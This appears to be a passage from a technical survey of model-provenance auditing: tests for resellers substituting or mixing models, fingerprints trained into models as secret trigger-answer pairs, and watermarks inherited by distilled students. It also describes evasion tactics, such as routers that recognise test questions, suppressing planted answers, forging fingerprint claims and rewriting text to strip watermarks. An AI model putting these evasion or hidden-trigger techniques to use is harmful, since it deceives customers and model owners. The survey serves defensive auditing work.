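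The match between the GPT-5 endpoints and GLM-4-9B is much less convincing. On AIME 2025, the GPT-5 endpoints of services A and E scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official version, and a model with 9 billion weights shouldn't come that close to GPT-5. It seems more likely that a stronger model missing from the list, or a mixture of models, produced the answers, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the advertised model on standard tests. The distances to GLM-4-9B were also large, at 20.9 and 23.5, while none of the eight official models was more than about 20.0 from its own entry on the list.

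Passing the tests doesn't prove that a service is genuine either. Zhang and colleagues point out that the seller may switch models the next day. A model can also be made to resemble a more expensive one, so a match may be false.

### When the right answer may not be on the list

Closed-set identification assumes that the suspect is on a list of known models and picks the one that matches best. Open-set identification also allows the answer "none of these". Zhang and colleagues' audit was closed-set, since LLMmap matched every endpoint to one of the 60 models on its list.

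*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder the open-set problem is. The method asks a model to write a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Language models are poor at this, and their sequences have characteristic biases. A classifier learns to match sequences to models using 57 statistics per sequence, 31 of them from a standard suite of randomness tests.

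Researchers wanted to help regulators check that a deployed model behaves like the audited one, so they treated each configuration as separate. Changing the system prompt, temperature or quantization level made a new configuration, and 25 open models gave 237 of them. They trained the classifier on about 300 sequences per configuration.

In the closed-set test, the classifier named the exact configuration 60% of the time from 8 queries, 77% from 32 and 83% from 64. A version of LLMmap retrained for the same task never exceeded 33%. Most of the classifier's errors confused two configurations of the same model, and it rarely misidentified the model.

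For the open-set test, the researchers left about 10% of the configurations out of the reference list. With 32 queries, the method flagged 41% of the samples from these unknown configurations, and 23% of its flags were correct. Out of 1,000 samples, about 96 would come from unknown configurations. The method would flag about 172 samples, of which only 39 would be from unknown configurations. It would misidentify the other 57 unknown samples as known configurations.

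These figures may understate how well the classifier would detect a seller running an entirely unfamiliar model. In 91% of cases, the classifier matched the unknown configuration to a known one that differed in only one respect, such as its system prompt. When every unknown configuration differed from all the known ones in at least two respects, the AUC for recognising unknowns rose from 0.69 to 0.85.

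### A changed system prompt, and tests of tool use

A seller can add a system prompt without changing the model. *AgentProv* reports a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. The scan compared the number of prompt tokens each provider reported with the number the official format should produce. The counts differed for 44% of the endpoints, in some cases because of a hidden system prompt.

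To see how this affects the tests, the AgentProv researchers tried each of three system prompts on five small open models without changing the weights. The prompts were a single blank space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. Model Equality Testing reported a difference in 10 of the 15 cases, the rank-based test in 8 and an adapted version of LLMmap in 3. The blank space alone triggered Model Equality Testing for three of the five models. These results correctly show that the answers differ, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the model is a different one. Zhang and colleagues' rule draws this distinction.

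AgentProv's own test examines which tools a model chooses. Tools are outside software that an AI agent can call, such as a calendar or an email program. The researchers expected a system prompt to affect this choice less than it affects the model's wording. The test has 20 tasks, each with several tools that would work equally well. The examiner gives each task 50 times to both the reference model and the service, shuffling the order of the tools.

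Suppose that for sending an email, the reference model picks Gmail 80% of the time, Outlook 15% and Yahoo 5%, while the service picks them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The squared differences add up to 0.25 + 0.2025 + 0.0025 = 0.455. The examiner sums these totals over all 20 tasks and applies a permutation test to the sum. The 1,000 queries typically cost less than a dollar.

AgentProv and Model Equality Testing both distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and raised no false alarms when comparing each model with itself. Their results differed when system prompts were added, where AgentProv raised one false alarm in 15 cases.

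The two tests also gave different results on a set of nine open models sold through OpenRouter. AgentProv flagged two and Model Equality Testing flagged eight. Five of the nine had extra prompt tokens, which may explain some of the disagreement. The researchers had no way to confirm which models the sellers were really running.

Fifteen cases, with one false alarm, are also too few to establish a low error rate. Even if the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.2% to 32%.

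### Allowing for legitimate settings

In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found more false alarms when they tested six existing methods on coding agents, which are services that write and run code for a customer. The provider of such a service controls the system prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model reasons before it answers. Each method wrongly flagged an honest service running the model Qwen3.5-27B in at least one of nine legitimate configurations.

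Some methods flagged honest services even in the default configuration. Across all models tested, LLMmap and Model Equality Testing each flagged 14.6% of honest services, and Lu and colleagues' reconstruction of AgentProv flagged 20%. At a rate of 14.6%, Zhang and colleagues' 24 endpoints would have produced three or four false alarms even if every seller were honest.

Collecting more data makes this problem worse, because a larger sample also makes legitimate differences easier to detect. In some of Lu and colleagues' measurements, the average false-positive rate on open models rose from 24% to 37% when they used four times as many tasks.

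CertClaim instead starts from a list of every configuration the provider is entitled to use. The examiner runs the advertised model in each one and accuses the provider only if none of them explains all the evidence. In this invented example, the entries are p-values:

| Configuration | Behaviour during coding tasks | Answers to separate test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.40 | 0.001 |
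| Reasoning off | 0.001 | 0.30 |

The coding behaviour fits only the first configuration, and the test answers fit only the second. CertClaim takes the smaller p-value in each row and doubles it to allow for the two kinds of evidence. The result is 0.002 for both rows, below the limit of 0.05, so the examiner rejects the provider's claim. If the first row had been 0.40 and 0.20, the examiner would have accepted that the service was running the advertised model with reasoning on.

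When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with only the default configuration of Qwen3.5-27B, 68.6% of audits led to false accusations. Comparing the same evidence with all nine configurations reduced this to 1.4%. CertClaim caught an average of 97% of substitutes at a 1% false-positive rate across 18 combinations of advertised model, agent software and task set. It missed some merged models, mainly those made largely from the advertised model's own weights.

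The result depends on what the list includes. For the Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints that did so badly on MedQA, an examiner would first have to decide whether the seller's promises to its customers allowed it to reduce the model's reasoning.

### Silent updates

A developer can also change the model behind a name without announcing it. If a customer compares a reseller's answers with official answers collected a month earlier, a difference may mean only that the official model has changed since.

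The customer can check this by querying the official service again on the same day. If the official answers have changed and now match the reseller's, an update explains the mismatch. If the reseller's answers match only the old official answers, the reseller is probably still running the earlier version. The reseller's service would then match a specific other model, but the cause might be neglect rather than fraud. Service A's DeepSeek-Chat could be such a case, since the nearest model on the list was an earlier DeepSeek version.

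### Services that mix models

A short test can now reveal when a service has fully replaced the advertised model with another. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a service five questions, 50 times each. Each question asks it to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. They tried this on 16 recent models, with each one standing in for every other. For the four advertised models they studied most closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost less than five cents. Substitution is harder to detect when a service sends only some requests to a cheaper model and the rest to the advertised one.

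They also estimate the proportion of requests that go to the substitute. If that proportion is π, the share of answers that name a particular option should be

(1 − π) × advertised model's share + π × substitute's share

Suppose the advertised model picks blue 70% of the time, the substitute picks it 20% of the time and the service picks it 55% of the time. Then π, the share of requests sent to the substitute, is (70 − 55) / (70 − 20), or 30%. A system prompt could also lower the advertised model's rate from 70% to 55%, so a single question is weak evidence of substitution. If the service is mixing the two models, every question should give roughly the same π, whereas a system prompt might change the answers to only some questions. Miao and colleagues caution that their test alone can't distinguish substitution from other changes to a service. They estimated π only in simulations where the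 proportion was constant. A router that recognised the test questions could also send them all to the advertised model.

AgentProv also becomes less sensitive when a service mixes models. It detected GPT-4o-mini sold as GPT-4o when 40% of requests went to the real model, but not when 50% did. With GPT-5.4-mini sold as GPT-5.4, it stopped detecting the substitution at 40%. The researchers argue that this limits what a dishonest seller can gain, but sending half of all requests to a cheaper model could still save a lot of money.

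*API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that don't fit. It scores each answer by how improbable it is under the advertised model compared with a typical answer from that model, measured in standard deviations. A changed setting tends to shift all the scores together, while a substitute produces a few unusually high ones. For example, 20 answers that all score 0.4 have the same average as 18 that score 0 and two that score 4, but the two high scores suggest that another model wrote those answers. Like the rank-based test, this method requires the advertised model's token probabilities, so it suits open models better than closed ones.

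## Identifiers planted in a model before release

Before releasing a model, its owner can train an identifier into it instead of searching for a trait that already sets it apart. The identifier is usually a set of secret questions with prearranged answers. The owner can later put these questions to a suspect service.

### Ten secret keys with one answer

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) extended this idea from older kinds of language model to models that generate text. Its ten secret keys were each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens followed by the word "FINGERPRINT", and all had the same answer, the Japanese word for "hedgehog". The researchers fine-tuned 11 models on these ten pairs mixed with ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute.

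The simplest version adjusted all of a model's weights, and benchmark scores fell severely. Further fine-tuning on other data also left only 32% to 44% of the keys working in ten of the 11 models. Another version kept every key working, but the owner needed the suspect model's weights to run the check. The researchers then put each key inside an ordinary-looking conversation and trained the model only on the answer, not on the meaningless key. With these changes, every key still worked in 11 of 12 fine-tuned models, and the owner could run the check without the weights.

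A dishonest claimant could still feed gibberish to someone else's model, record the reply and claim to have planted the pair long ago. The paper suggests that preventing such claims might require a trusted third party.

### Chain & Hash

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, try to do without the third party by letting a cryptographic hash choose the answers. They list five properties that a planted identifier needs:

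- **Transparency:** the model performs as well as before, and nobody can spot the planted pairs statistically.
- **Efficiency:** checking a suspect takes few queries and little computing.
- **Persistence:** the answers still appear when an operator adds a system prompt or filters the replies.
- **Robustness:** the answers survive changes to the weights, such as fine-tuning and quantization.
- **Unforgeability:** nobody can fabricate a claim from answers they have observed.

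The owner begins with a set Q of ten questions. These can be strings of random tokens or natural questions on rare subjects. The owner also makes a list R of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question q_i, the owner calculates

H_i = Hash(q_i ∥ Q ∥ R)

where ∥ means joining texts end to end. The last byte of H_i is a number from 0 to 255, and it picks the answer. If the hash ends in 2f, which is 47 in hexadecimal, the model has to learn answer 47. Every hash includes the whole of Q, so changing one letter of one question redraws all ten answers. This dependence is the "chain" in the name.

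The training minimises L_fp + λL_KL. The first term penalises wrong answers to the secret questions, and the second penalises changes in the model's answers to ordinary prompts. Russinovich and colleagues also surround the secret questions with random tokens and pair them with many system prompts, so that the model learns to give the planted answer regardless of the surrounding text.

### How often an innocent model would match

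An owner using Chain & Hash claims a suspect if it gives the planted answer to at least two of the ten questions. If the hash picks each of the 256 answers equally often, an independent model has at most a 1/256 chance of matching any one question. The chance of two or more matches is then at most

1 − (255/256)¹⁰ − 10 × (1/256) × (255/256)⁹ ≈ 0.0007

or about 7 in 10,000.

The calculation holds even if the suspect favours some answers over others. A service that opens every reply with "Sure" has only a 1 in 256 chance of matching the answer assigned to a given question, because that is how often the hash assigns "Sure". The assigned answers do have to be evenly spread. If an owner picked "Sure" by hand for all ten questions, an independent model that opens a fifth of its replies with that word would match at least two of them 62% of the time.

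The false-positive rate of 7 in 10,000 is an average over all possible draws, so even a fair draw can turn out badly. If the hash assigns "Sure" to two questions, any model that often answers "Sure" is likely to be falsely flagged. The owner can guard against this by trying the questions on unrelated models first. Russinovich and colleagues measured four models before planting anything in them, and the average probability of the assigned answers was below 1 in 1,000 in each. Using 1 in 1,000 instead of 1/256, they calculate a false-positive rate of about 4.5 in 100,000.

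### Inventing a secret afterwards

A forger who has seen a model's replies must find questions to which the hash assigns those replies. Nobody knows how to make a secure hash produce a chosen result, so the forger can only guess. Russinovich and colleagues put the chance of guessing all ten answers at (1/256)¹⁰, or roughly 1 in 10²⁴, and conclude that forgery is infeasible.

However, the rule requires only two matches, which are easy to forge if the claimant can choose the list of answers freely. A forger could record a model's replies to ten questions, include them in a list of 256 answers, and reorder the list until the hash assigns the recorded reply to two of the questions. This would need about 1,500 attempts on average and take a computer well under a second. Requiring eight matches would raise the number of attempts above 10¹⁷. An unaltered copy that gives each planted answer 90% of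 the time would still pass 93% of the time, but a fine-tuned copy might not.

The other defence, which Tsai and colleagues suggest for RoFL, is for the owner to publish a dated hash of the questions and the answer list before releasing the model. A forger who makes this commitment before the model exists has no replies to work from. The owner should be able to commit to only one set per model, though, since someone who published 1,500 commitments would have a good chance of finding one that matched.

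A thief can also plant new pairs in a stolen copy, so that the copy passes both the thief's test and the owner's. Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by testing the earliest public version of the model, on which only the owner's pairs work.

### System prompts and fine-tuning

Planted answers easily fail when someone changes how the model is run, unless the model was trained to handle such changes. When training did not include varied system prompts, an instruction to talk like a pirate made Chain & Hash fail on all three instruction-tuned models. After training with varied system prompts, random-token questions produced the planted answer more than 99% of the time under seven different system prompts, and natural questions did so 82.8% of the time on average.

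Fine-tuning makes the planted answers less reliable, so the owner may have to repeat the questions. Russinovich and colleagues calculated how many rounds would give a 99% chance of seeing two different planted answers. For Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a common set of instructions, one or two rounds were enough with random-token questions. Natural questions needed 270 rounds under the least favourable system prompt. Repetition also makes false matches more likely. If an independent model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of matching each question in each round, it has about a 2% chance of matching at least two questions within 25 rounds, and more than a 70% chance within 270. An owner would therefore have to fix the number of rounds in advance.

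Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) had much worse results with Chain & Hash in *KinGuard*. They planted the pairs in three models and fine-tuned each on three datasets. None of the planted answers survived in eight of the nine cases, and 10% survived in the ninth. Their tests included the same base model and Alpaca data as the more favourable results above. One difference is that Russinovich and colleagues let the owner adapt the format of the questions to the fine-tuned base model. Xu and colleagues were also promoting a competing method. Until someone reconciles the two sets of results, an owner can't count on the pairs surviving even routine fine-tuning.

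KinGuard plants private knowledge in a model instead of fixed answers. This deliberately creates the kind of evidence that the bamboo slips provided by accident in the Llama3-V case. Xu and colleagues trained models on more than 300 stories about two invented families. To check a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of a story and measures how closely its continuation resembles the real one. After fine-tuning, the AUC for telling these stories from other texts ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. A model that had never seen the stories scored 0.55, so a score of 0.62 is weak evidence of copying. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) also avoids fixed answers. It plants a statistical mark that appears only when the model writes about one subject, such as health, and detects the mark over many queries.

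### How many secrets fit in one model

Planted questions, like purpose-built ones, may stop working once the operator of a suspect model has seen them. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore advise owners to assume that each question-and-answer pair becomes useless after one test. An owner with only ten pairs may get one reliable check.

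Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs of secret questions and answers in Llama-3.1-8B, which they say is about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could manage. They report little loss on a standard group of benchmarks. The questions are natural sentences. Training a model to give completely random answers to such questions damages it, because its usual behaviour has to change a lot, so they chose answers that are unusual but still sensible.

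Suppose a model's next word would be "blue" with probability 50%, "grey" 32%, "white" 6%, "red" 4% and "pink" 2%. The method removes the most likely words until the removed words account for at least 80% of the probability, so it removes "blue" and "grey". It then picks at random from the next k words. With k = 3, the planted answer is "white", "red" or "pink".

During training, Nasery and colleagues also mix in text generated by the original model and repeatedly pull the weights back towards their original values.

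Sensible answers are easier to match by accident. An independent model might also favour "white", but it can't know which of the three words the owner drew, so its chance of matching is at most 1/3 on average. If the owner asks M questions and claims the model when more than m answers match, the false-positive rate is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With ten questions, k = 3 and a threshold of six, this limit is 24%, which is too high to be useful. With 100 questions and a threshold of 60, it is less than one in a million. At 100 questions per check, 24,576 pairs would be enough for 245 checks. Raising k to 10 would lower the limit, and Nasery and colleagues found that this did little further harm to the model.

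An owner who gives the model to several companies can find out which copy leaked by planting a different set of pairs in each. But two of the companies could run their copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree, so only pairs that both copies share would still work. Russinovich and colleagues therefore make every two copies share at least two pairs. For 100 companies, that requires 9,900 pairs in total and 198 in each copy.

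### Surviving a merge

Merging a model with others weakens any identifier its owner planted. If a weight is 0.50 in a public base model and 0.60 in the owner's fine-tuned version, a merge that gives the owner's model a 10% share moves the weight only to 0.51. In *MergePrint*, Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) found that the pairs from Instructional Fingerprinting nearly disappeared when the owner's share was 50% or less.

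MergePrint rehearses the dilution during training. If θ_b stands for the base model's weights and θ_o for the owner's, the training uses a simulated merge:

θ = θ_b + α(θ_o − θ_b)

With α = 0.1, the simulated model contains only a tenth of the owner's changes. Training adjusts θ_o until even this model gives the planted answer. Before training, a gradient-guided search finds a question that makes the answer fairly likely in a simulated merge but not in the base model, so the weights need only a small adjustment.

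In three-way merges where the owner's model had a 10% share, the planted answer still appeared at least 93% of the time. It also survived merging with six other models in equal shares, except that one merging method erased it when the sixth was added. All the models tested derived from the same base, Llama-2-7B, so the results apply to owners of fine-tuned models and don't show whether the method would work for a company that trained its model from scratch.

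### When the thief controls the service

The thief's software can edit a reply before anyone sees it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) tested this against 16 of Nasery and colleagues' prompt-and-answer pairs. Blocking the model's most probable tokens at the start of a reply kept the planted answer from appearing there, but it often appeared later in the reply. A stronger attack hid the answer throughout the reply while reducing the model's performance by less than 5%.

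*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted identifier that is checked with a secret key. A registration authority picks a key of 32 hexadecimal digits and uses it to create an encoder, a small network that turns text into a coded string. The owner trains the model to turn these strings back into the original text. In a dispute, a judge encodes a passage, sends the string to the suspect service and measures how closely the reply resembles the passage. The judge accepts an approximate match, and an error-correcting code repairs some kinds of tampering.

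The encoder stays outside the model, so a thief can't find it by inspecting the weights. The judge can use a new passage each time, so the secret can still be used after one hearing. When Xiong and colleagues simulated a thief training the model to forget one exposed pair, iSeal kept working, while two earlier methods failed within a few rounds. iSeal also withstood deleted words, synonyms and paraphrasing.

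The coded strings aren't natural language, so a thief could refuse to answer anything that looks like one. Russinovich and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a service could defeat any black-box test by giving the same reply to everything, but refusing only strange inputs would do far less damage to the thief's service. iSeal also depends on a trusted authority and judge, which Chain & Hash was meant to make unnecessary.

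### What planting costs

Critics of planting usually argue that it makes the model worse, costs extra training and can't help with models already released.

The evidence on quality is mixed. The table shows how benchmark results changed after planting:

| Method | Who measured it | Models tested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Yamabe and colleagues | 2 | 0.92 and 1.21 points, up or down |
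| Instructional Fingerprinting | Xiong and colleagues | 4 | −4 to −15 points |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Xu and colleagues | 3 | 0 to +0.8 points |
| Chain & Hash | Russinovich and colleagues | 3 instruction-tuned | −3.2% to +1.6% on single benchmarks |
| Chain & Hash | Xu and colleagues | 3 | −0.1 to −1.1 points |
| MergePrint | Yamabe and colleagues | 2 | 0.15 and 0.45 points, up or down |
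| iSeal | Xiong and colleagues | 4 | −1 to −9 points |
| KinGuard | Xu and colleagues | 3 | +1.1 to +2.9 points |

Instructional Fingerprinting appears harmless in one team's tests but very damaging in another's. The original paper found a similar gap between its own versions of the method, so the details of the training probably explain much of the difference. For Chain & Hash and MergePrint, the losses are mostly around one point or less. Some of the changes may be noise or side effects. For example, the KinGuard figures imply that stories about invented families improved a model's scientific reasoning, which seems unlikely.

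Chain & Hash had larger effects on the base version of Llama-3-8B. With natural questions, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell by 6.2% and its instruction-following score rose by 17%. Russinovich and colleagues attribute the improvement to the varied prompts used in training.

Benchmarks can also miss damage. When Russinovich and colleagues tested Nasery and colleagues' method, the planted answers appeared less than 10% of the time when the model was told to do things like talk like a pirate. Changing a setting raised this to about 90%, but the model then no longer reliably followed system prompts in ordinary use, which a business customer would notice quickly.

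The extra training needed to plant an identifier is a weak objection to the method, at least for small models. MergePrint took under ten minutes, and iSeal took five minutes on a model with 13 billion weights. Chain & Hash took between 8 minutes and about ten hours on eight graphics processors. Even the slowest run used roughly as much processor time as ProFLingo's search for 50 questions that exploit a model's natural behaviour. None of these studies planted an identifier in a model as large as the leading commercial systems. Developers of those systems would also want to repeat their safety tests after the extra training.

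The last objection is correct for weights that other people already have. But customers of a closed-weight model never receive the weights, so its owner can plant pairs long after launch, and any copy stolen later will contain them.

### What planting gains

An owner who chooses the planted pairs at random can calculate a limit on the false-positive rate before there is any suspect. The limit holds even for a competitor that used the same training data, provided it never had access to the secret pairs. With a natural fingerprint, the false-positive rate depends on which independent models the examiner happens to test.

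In the earlier example of 1,000 services with 10 copies among them, only about a quarter of a typical black-box test's alarms were correct. Suppose that a test for a planted identifier catches nine of the copies and has a false-positive rate of 7 in 10,000. It would wrongly flag 0.7 of the 990 independent services on average, so about 93% of its alarms would be correct. The weak point is the assumption that it catches nine copies. If fine-tuning erases the pairs as thoroughly as Xu and colleagues found, the test may catch no altered copies, and a failed match would be little evidence that the service was independent.

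Planted pairs also don't help much against distillation. The model gives the planted answer only when someone asks the secret question, and a competitor collecting answers to ordinary prompts will almost never ask it. Yamabe and colleagues therefore think a model trained on those answers is very unlikely to learn the pair.

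## Text watermarks that pass into a student model

Unlike planted question-and-answer pairs, a text watermark is present throughout a model's ordinary answers, so anyone who trains a student model on those answers also trains it on the watermark.

### Green lists and the z-score

Many text watermarks build on the scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before the model picks each token, the software combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token. Because the lists change with the preceding token, a token that is green in one place may be red in another. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens in a passage, without access to the model.

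With δ = 2, the watermark multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If a model gives "grey" (green) and "overcast" (red) equal probability, the watermark raises the probability of "grey" to 88%. But if the model gives a red word such as "Mathematica" a probability of 99.9%, the watermark lowers it only to 99.3%. Facts, quotations and most computer code allow few choices of next word, so they carry little of the watermark.

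If γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list, text from any other source should contain about γT green tokens out of T. The z-score measures how far the actual count G is above that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 1,000-token passage contains 560 green tokens. The expected number in unmarked text is 500, with a standard deviation of 15.8, so z is about 3.8. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000. This passage falls just short of the threshold and would need at least 564 green tokens to exceed it.

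Detecting a fainter pattern takes far more text. If 51% of tokens are green, z is 0.02√T, which reaches 4 only at 40,000 tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found an average of about 160 green tokens in watermarked 200-token passages, and 98% of those passages exceeded the threshold.

### Why repeated phrases count only once

The formula assumes that each token's colour is independent, but a repeated phrase has the same colours each time. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article about Barack Obama gains a green token every time the full name appears.

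Suppose an unwatermarked contract of 1,000 tokens repeats a 20-token clause 20 times, and 14 of the clause's tokens happen to be green. The repeated clause supplies 280 green tokens out of 400. If half of the other 600 tokens are green, the total is 580 and z is 5.1, a false alarm. Counting the clause only once leaves 314 green tokens out of 620, and z falls to 0.3. Detectors therefore count each combination of a token and its preceding context only once.

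### How a student picks up the pattern

A student learns which words tend to follow which. If "grey" is on the green list after "was", the teacher's answers contain "was grey" unusually often, and the student learns to write it slightly too often as well. The student learns many separate preferences like this, each tied to a context in its training data, but not the rule that generates the lists. In other contexts, it chooses green words no more often than a model that wasn't trained on watermarked text, so the overall excess of green words is small.

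Watermarks that don't favour a fixed list of words also pass into student models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only the source of the randomness. The key and the last few words determine whether the model writes "grey" or "overcast", and overall each word still appears about as often as it would without the watermark. But after the same few words, the same key pushes the choice the same way, and a student can learn that preference.

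Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that an owner can detect this inheritance. They generated 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with Llama-2-chat-7B. They then fine-tuned the original Llama 7B on mixtures in which between 0% and 100% of the data carried a green-list watermark. These were their results:

| Does the owner have the answers used in training? | Access to the student | Watermarked share of training data | p-value |
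|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Weights | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Yes | Text only | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| No | Weights | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| No | Weights | 10% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| No | Text only | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

The last row describes the most realistic case for a commercial dispute, because a competitor can collect answers through many accounts and then offer the student only as a paid service. In that case, the owner prompts the student about 10,000 times and scores only tokens whose preceding context is common in the teacher's watermarked text. If the owner has the student's weights, they can feed watermarked text into the student and check which token it favours at every step.

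Removing repeats matters even more in this test. The prompts contain watermarked text, so a student that copies a phrase from a prompt seems to produce green tokens of its own. When Sander and colleagues didn't exclude these copied phrases, students that had never trained on watermarked text had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Excluding them raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

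A watermark is harder to detect in a student model when its window, the number of preceding tokens that determine each green list, is longer. The average p-value for a student was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a window of one token, about 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and 0.04 with four, although the watermark was about equally easy to detect in the training text itself. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token contexts and 10¹⁸ four-token ones. Longer contexts rarely recur, so the student has little chance to learn which tokens the watermark favours after each one.

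### Watermark Basins: comparing directions instead of counting tokens

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test that doesn't depend on exact contexts recurring. They first fine-tuned two copies of a model, one on watermarked answers and one on clean answers from the same teacher, and compared the resulting weights. Most of the change was the same in both students because they had learned the same task. The watermark added a faint change in a direction specific to its key. Moving the weights a little along that direction destroyed the watermark, while much larger moves along the task direction left it detectable. The "basin" is the region of weights where the watermark remains detectable, which is narrow along the key's direction and broad along the task direction.

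An owner who sees only the suspect's text can't measure its weights, so the test estimates the direction indirectly:

1. The owner has the teacher answer 512 prompts under the real key, then again under each of 999 decoy keys that the service has never used.
2. The owner runs each set of answers through a small model, the probe, and calculates how the probe's weights would have to change to make the answers more probable. The average change is that key's direction, Δ_k. The suspect's answers to 1,900 other prompts give its direction, Δ_s, in the same way.
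3. All these directions are similar, because all the texts solve mathematics problems in much the same style. The owner uses text from 43 models that never trained on the watermark to find the 100 main ways in which ordinary answers vary, and subtracts those components.
4. The score S(k) is the cosine similarity between what remains of Δ_s and Δ_k.

Subtracting the shared component makes the real key easier to distinguish from a decoy. Suppose the suspect's direction is (10, 1, 0), the real key's is (10, 2, 0) and a decoy's is (10, 0, 2), where the first number is the shared component. The suspect's similarity to the real key is 0.995, barely higher than its 0.976 similarity to the decoy. After the subtraction, its similarity is 1 to the real key and 0 to the decoy.

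The test computes the p-value from the real key's rank among the decoys, using the training-order test's formula with decoy keys in place of reshuffled orders. If three of the 999 decoys score at least as high as the real key, p is (1 + 3)/1,000, or 0.004. If none do, p is 0.001, the lowest possible value. For a model that never trained on the watermarked text, the real key is no more likely to score high than any decoy.

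The owner needs only text from the suspect model, not weights, token probabilities or training data. Preparing the 1,000 keys takes about 450 hours on one graphics processor. Each audit then takes about 1.6 hours of computing. The suspect must also generate roughly 10 million tokens of answers per audit at the default settings.

### How often the test finds a student

Chang and colleagues trained students from 24 starting models with between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights. Each student learned from 1,900 watermarked mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. With up to 50 students per starting model, there were about 1,200 students for each window length. The table compares the test with the text-only method of Sander and colleagues:

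| Window | Basin test, p ≤ 0.05 | Basin test, p ≤ 0.001 | Token counting, p ≤ 0.05 | Token counting, p ≤ 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 92% | 79% | 71% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 86% | 66% | 52% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 80% | 45% | 20% | 1% |

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained one student model, Qwen2.5-3B, on each of four teachers with between 8 billion and 120 billion weights. At a window of three tokens and a threshold of 0.05, the basin test detected 96% to 100% of the students for every teacher, while token counting detected 18% to 93%. At the strictest threshold, the basin test still detected every student of Llama-3.1-8B but only 30% of those of gpt-oss-120B, so the choice of teacher affects detection more at that threshold.

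Chang and colleagues argue that the test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, which would mean a competitor could escape detection only by ending up with a poor model. This explains many of the misses, but some capable students also escaped. Students built on the smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, solved under 2% of a standard set of school maths problems and were hard to detect. Students built on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of the problems, but with a three-token window the test caught only 24% of them at the strictest threshold.

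If the API allows it, a competitor can also collect answers at a low temperature, which leaves the watermark fewer choices to influence. With a three-token window and a threshold of 0.01, the basin test detected 99% of students when the teacher's temperature was 1.0, 93% at 0.7 and 51% at 0.5. With a one-token window, it detected every student at all three temperatures, while the share detected by token counting fell from 43% to 7% as the temperature dropped.

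As with Chain & Hash, the false-positive rate is correct only on average over random draws, so an owner should first try the key on unrelated models. At a threshold of 5%, the median key wrongly flagged 4.3% of clean samples, and the worst of the 1,000 keys flagged 23% to 26%. In a test of that size, chance alone would give the worst key a rate of about 13.5%, so some keys really are worse than others.

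### Mixed data, rewriting and further training

A competitor rarely trains on one teacher's answers exactly as received. The basin test, with a three-token window and a threshold of 0.01, did no better than chance when at most 10% of the 1,900 solutions were watermarked. It caught over 90% of students once 75% of the solutions were watermarked. Sander and colleagues detected much smaller shares of watermarked text, but they used a shorter window and far more data, so 10% of their training set was over a million tokens. The amount of watermarked text may matter as well as its share.

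Detection also depends on how the student is fine-tuned. Chang and colleagues trained their students through adapters, and detection fell from 100% to 16% when they used a much smaller adapter. The owner also has to guess what the student was trained on, in order to test it with similar prompts. For students trained on one collection of mathematics problems, detection was 83% when the test prompts were other problems from that collection, 10% with school mathematics, 4% with coding questions and 1% with general chat.

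Rewriting the answers before training, or training the student further afterwards, can hide the watermark almost completely. The table shows the share of students that the basin test detected at a threshold of 0.05, where chance would give 5%:

| What the competitor did | 1-token window | 3-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Used the answers unchanged | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrote them mildly | 100% | 90% |
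| Rewrote them moderately | 33% | 5% |
| Rewrote them aggressively | 13% | 0% |
| Trained the student further by reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned it further on multilingual mathematics | 33% | 21% |
| Fine-tuned it further on code and science | 3% | 6% |

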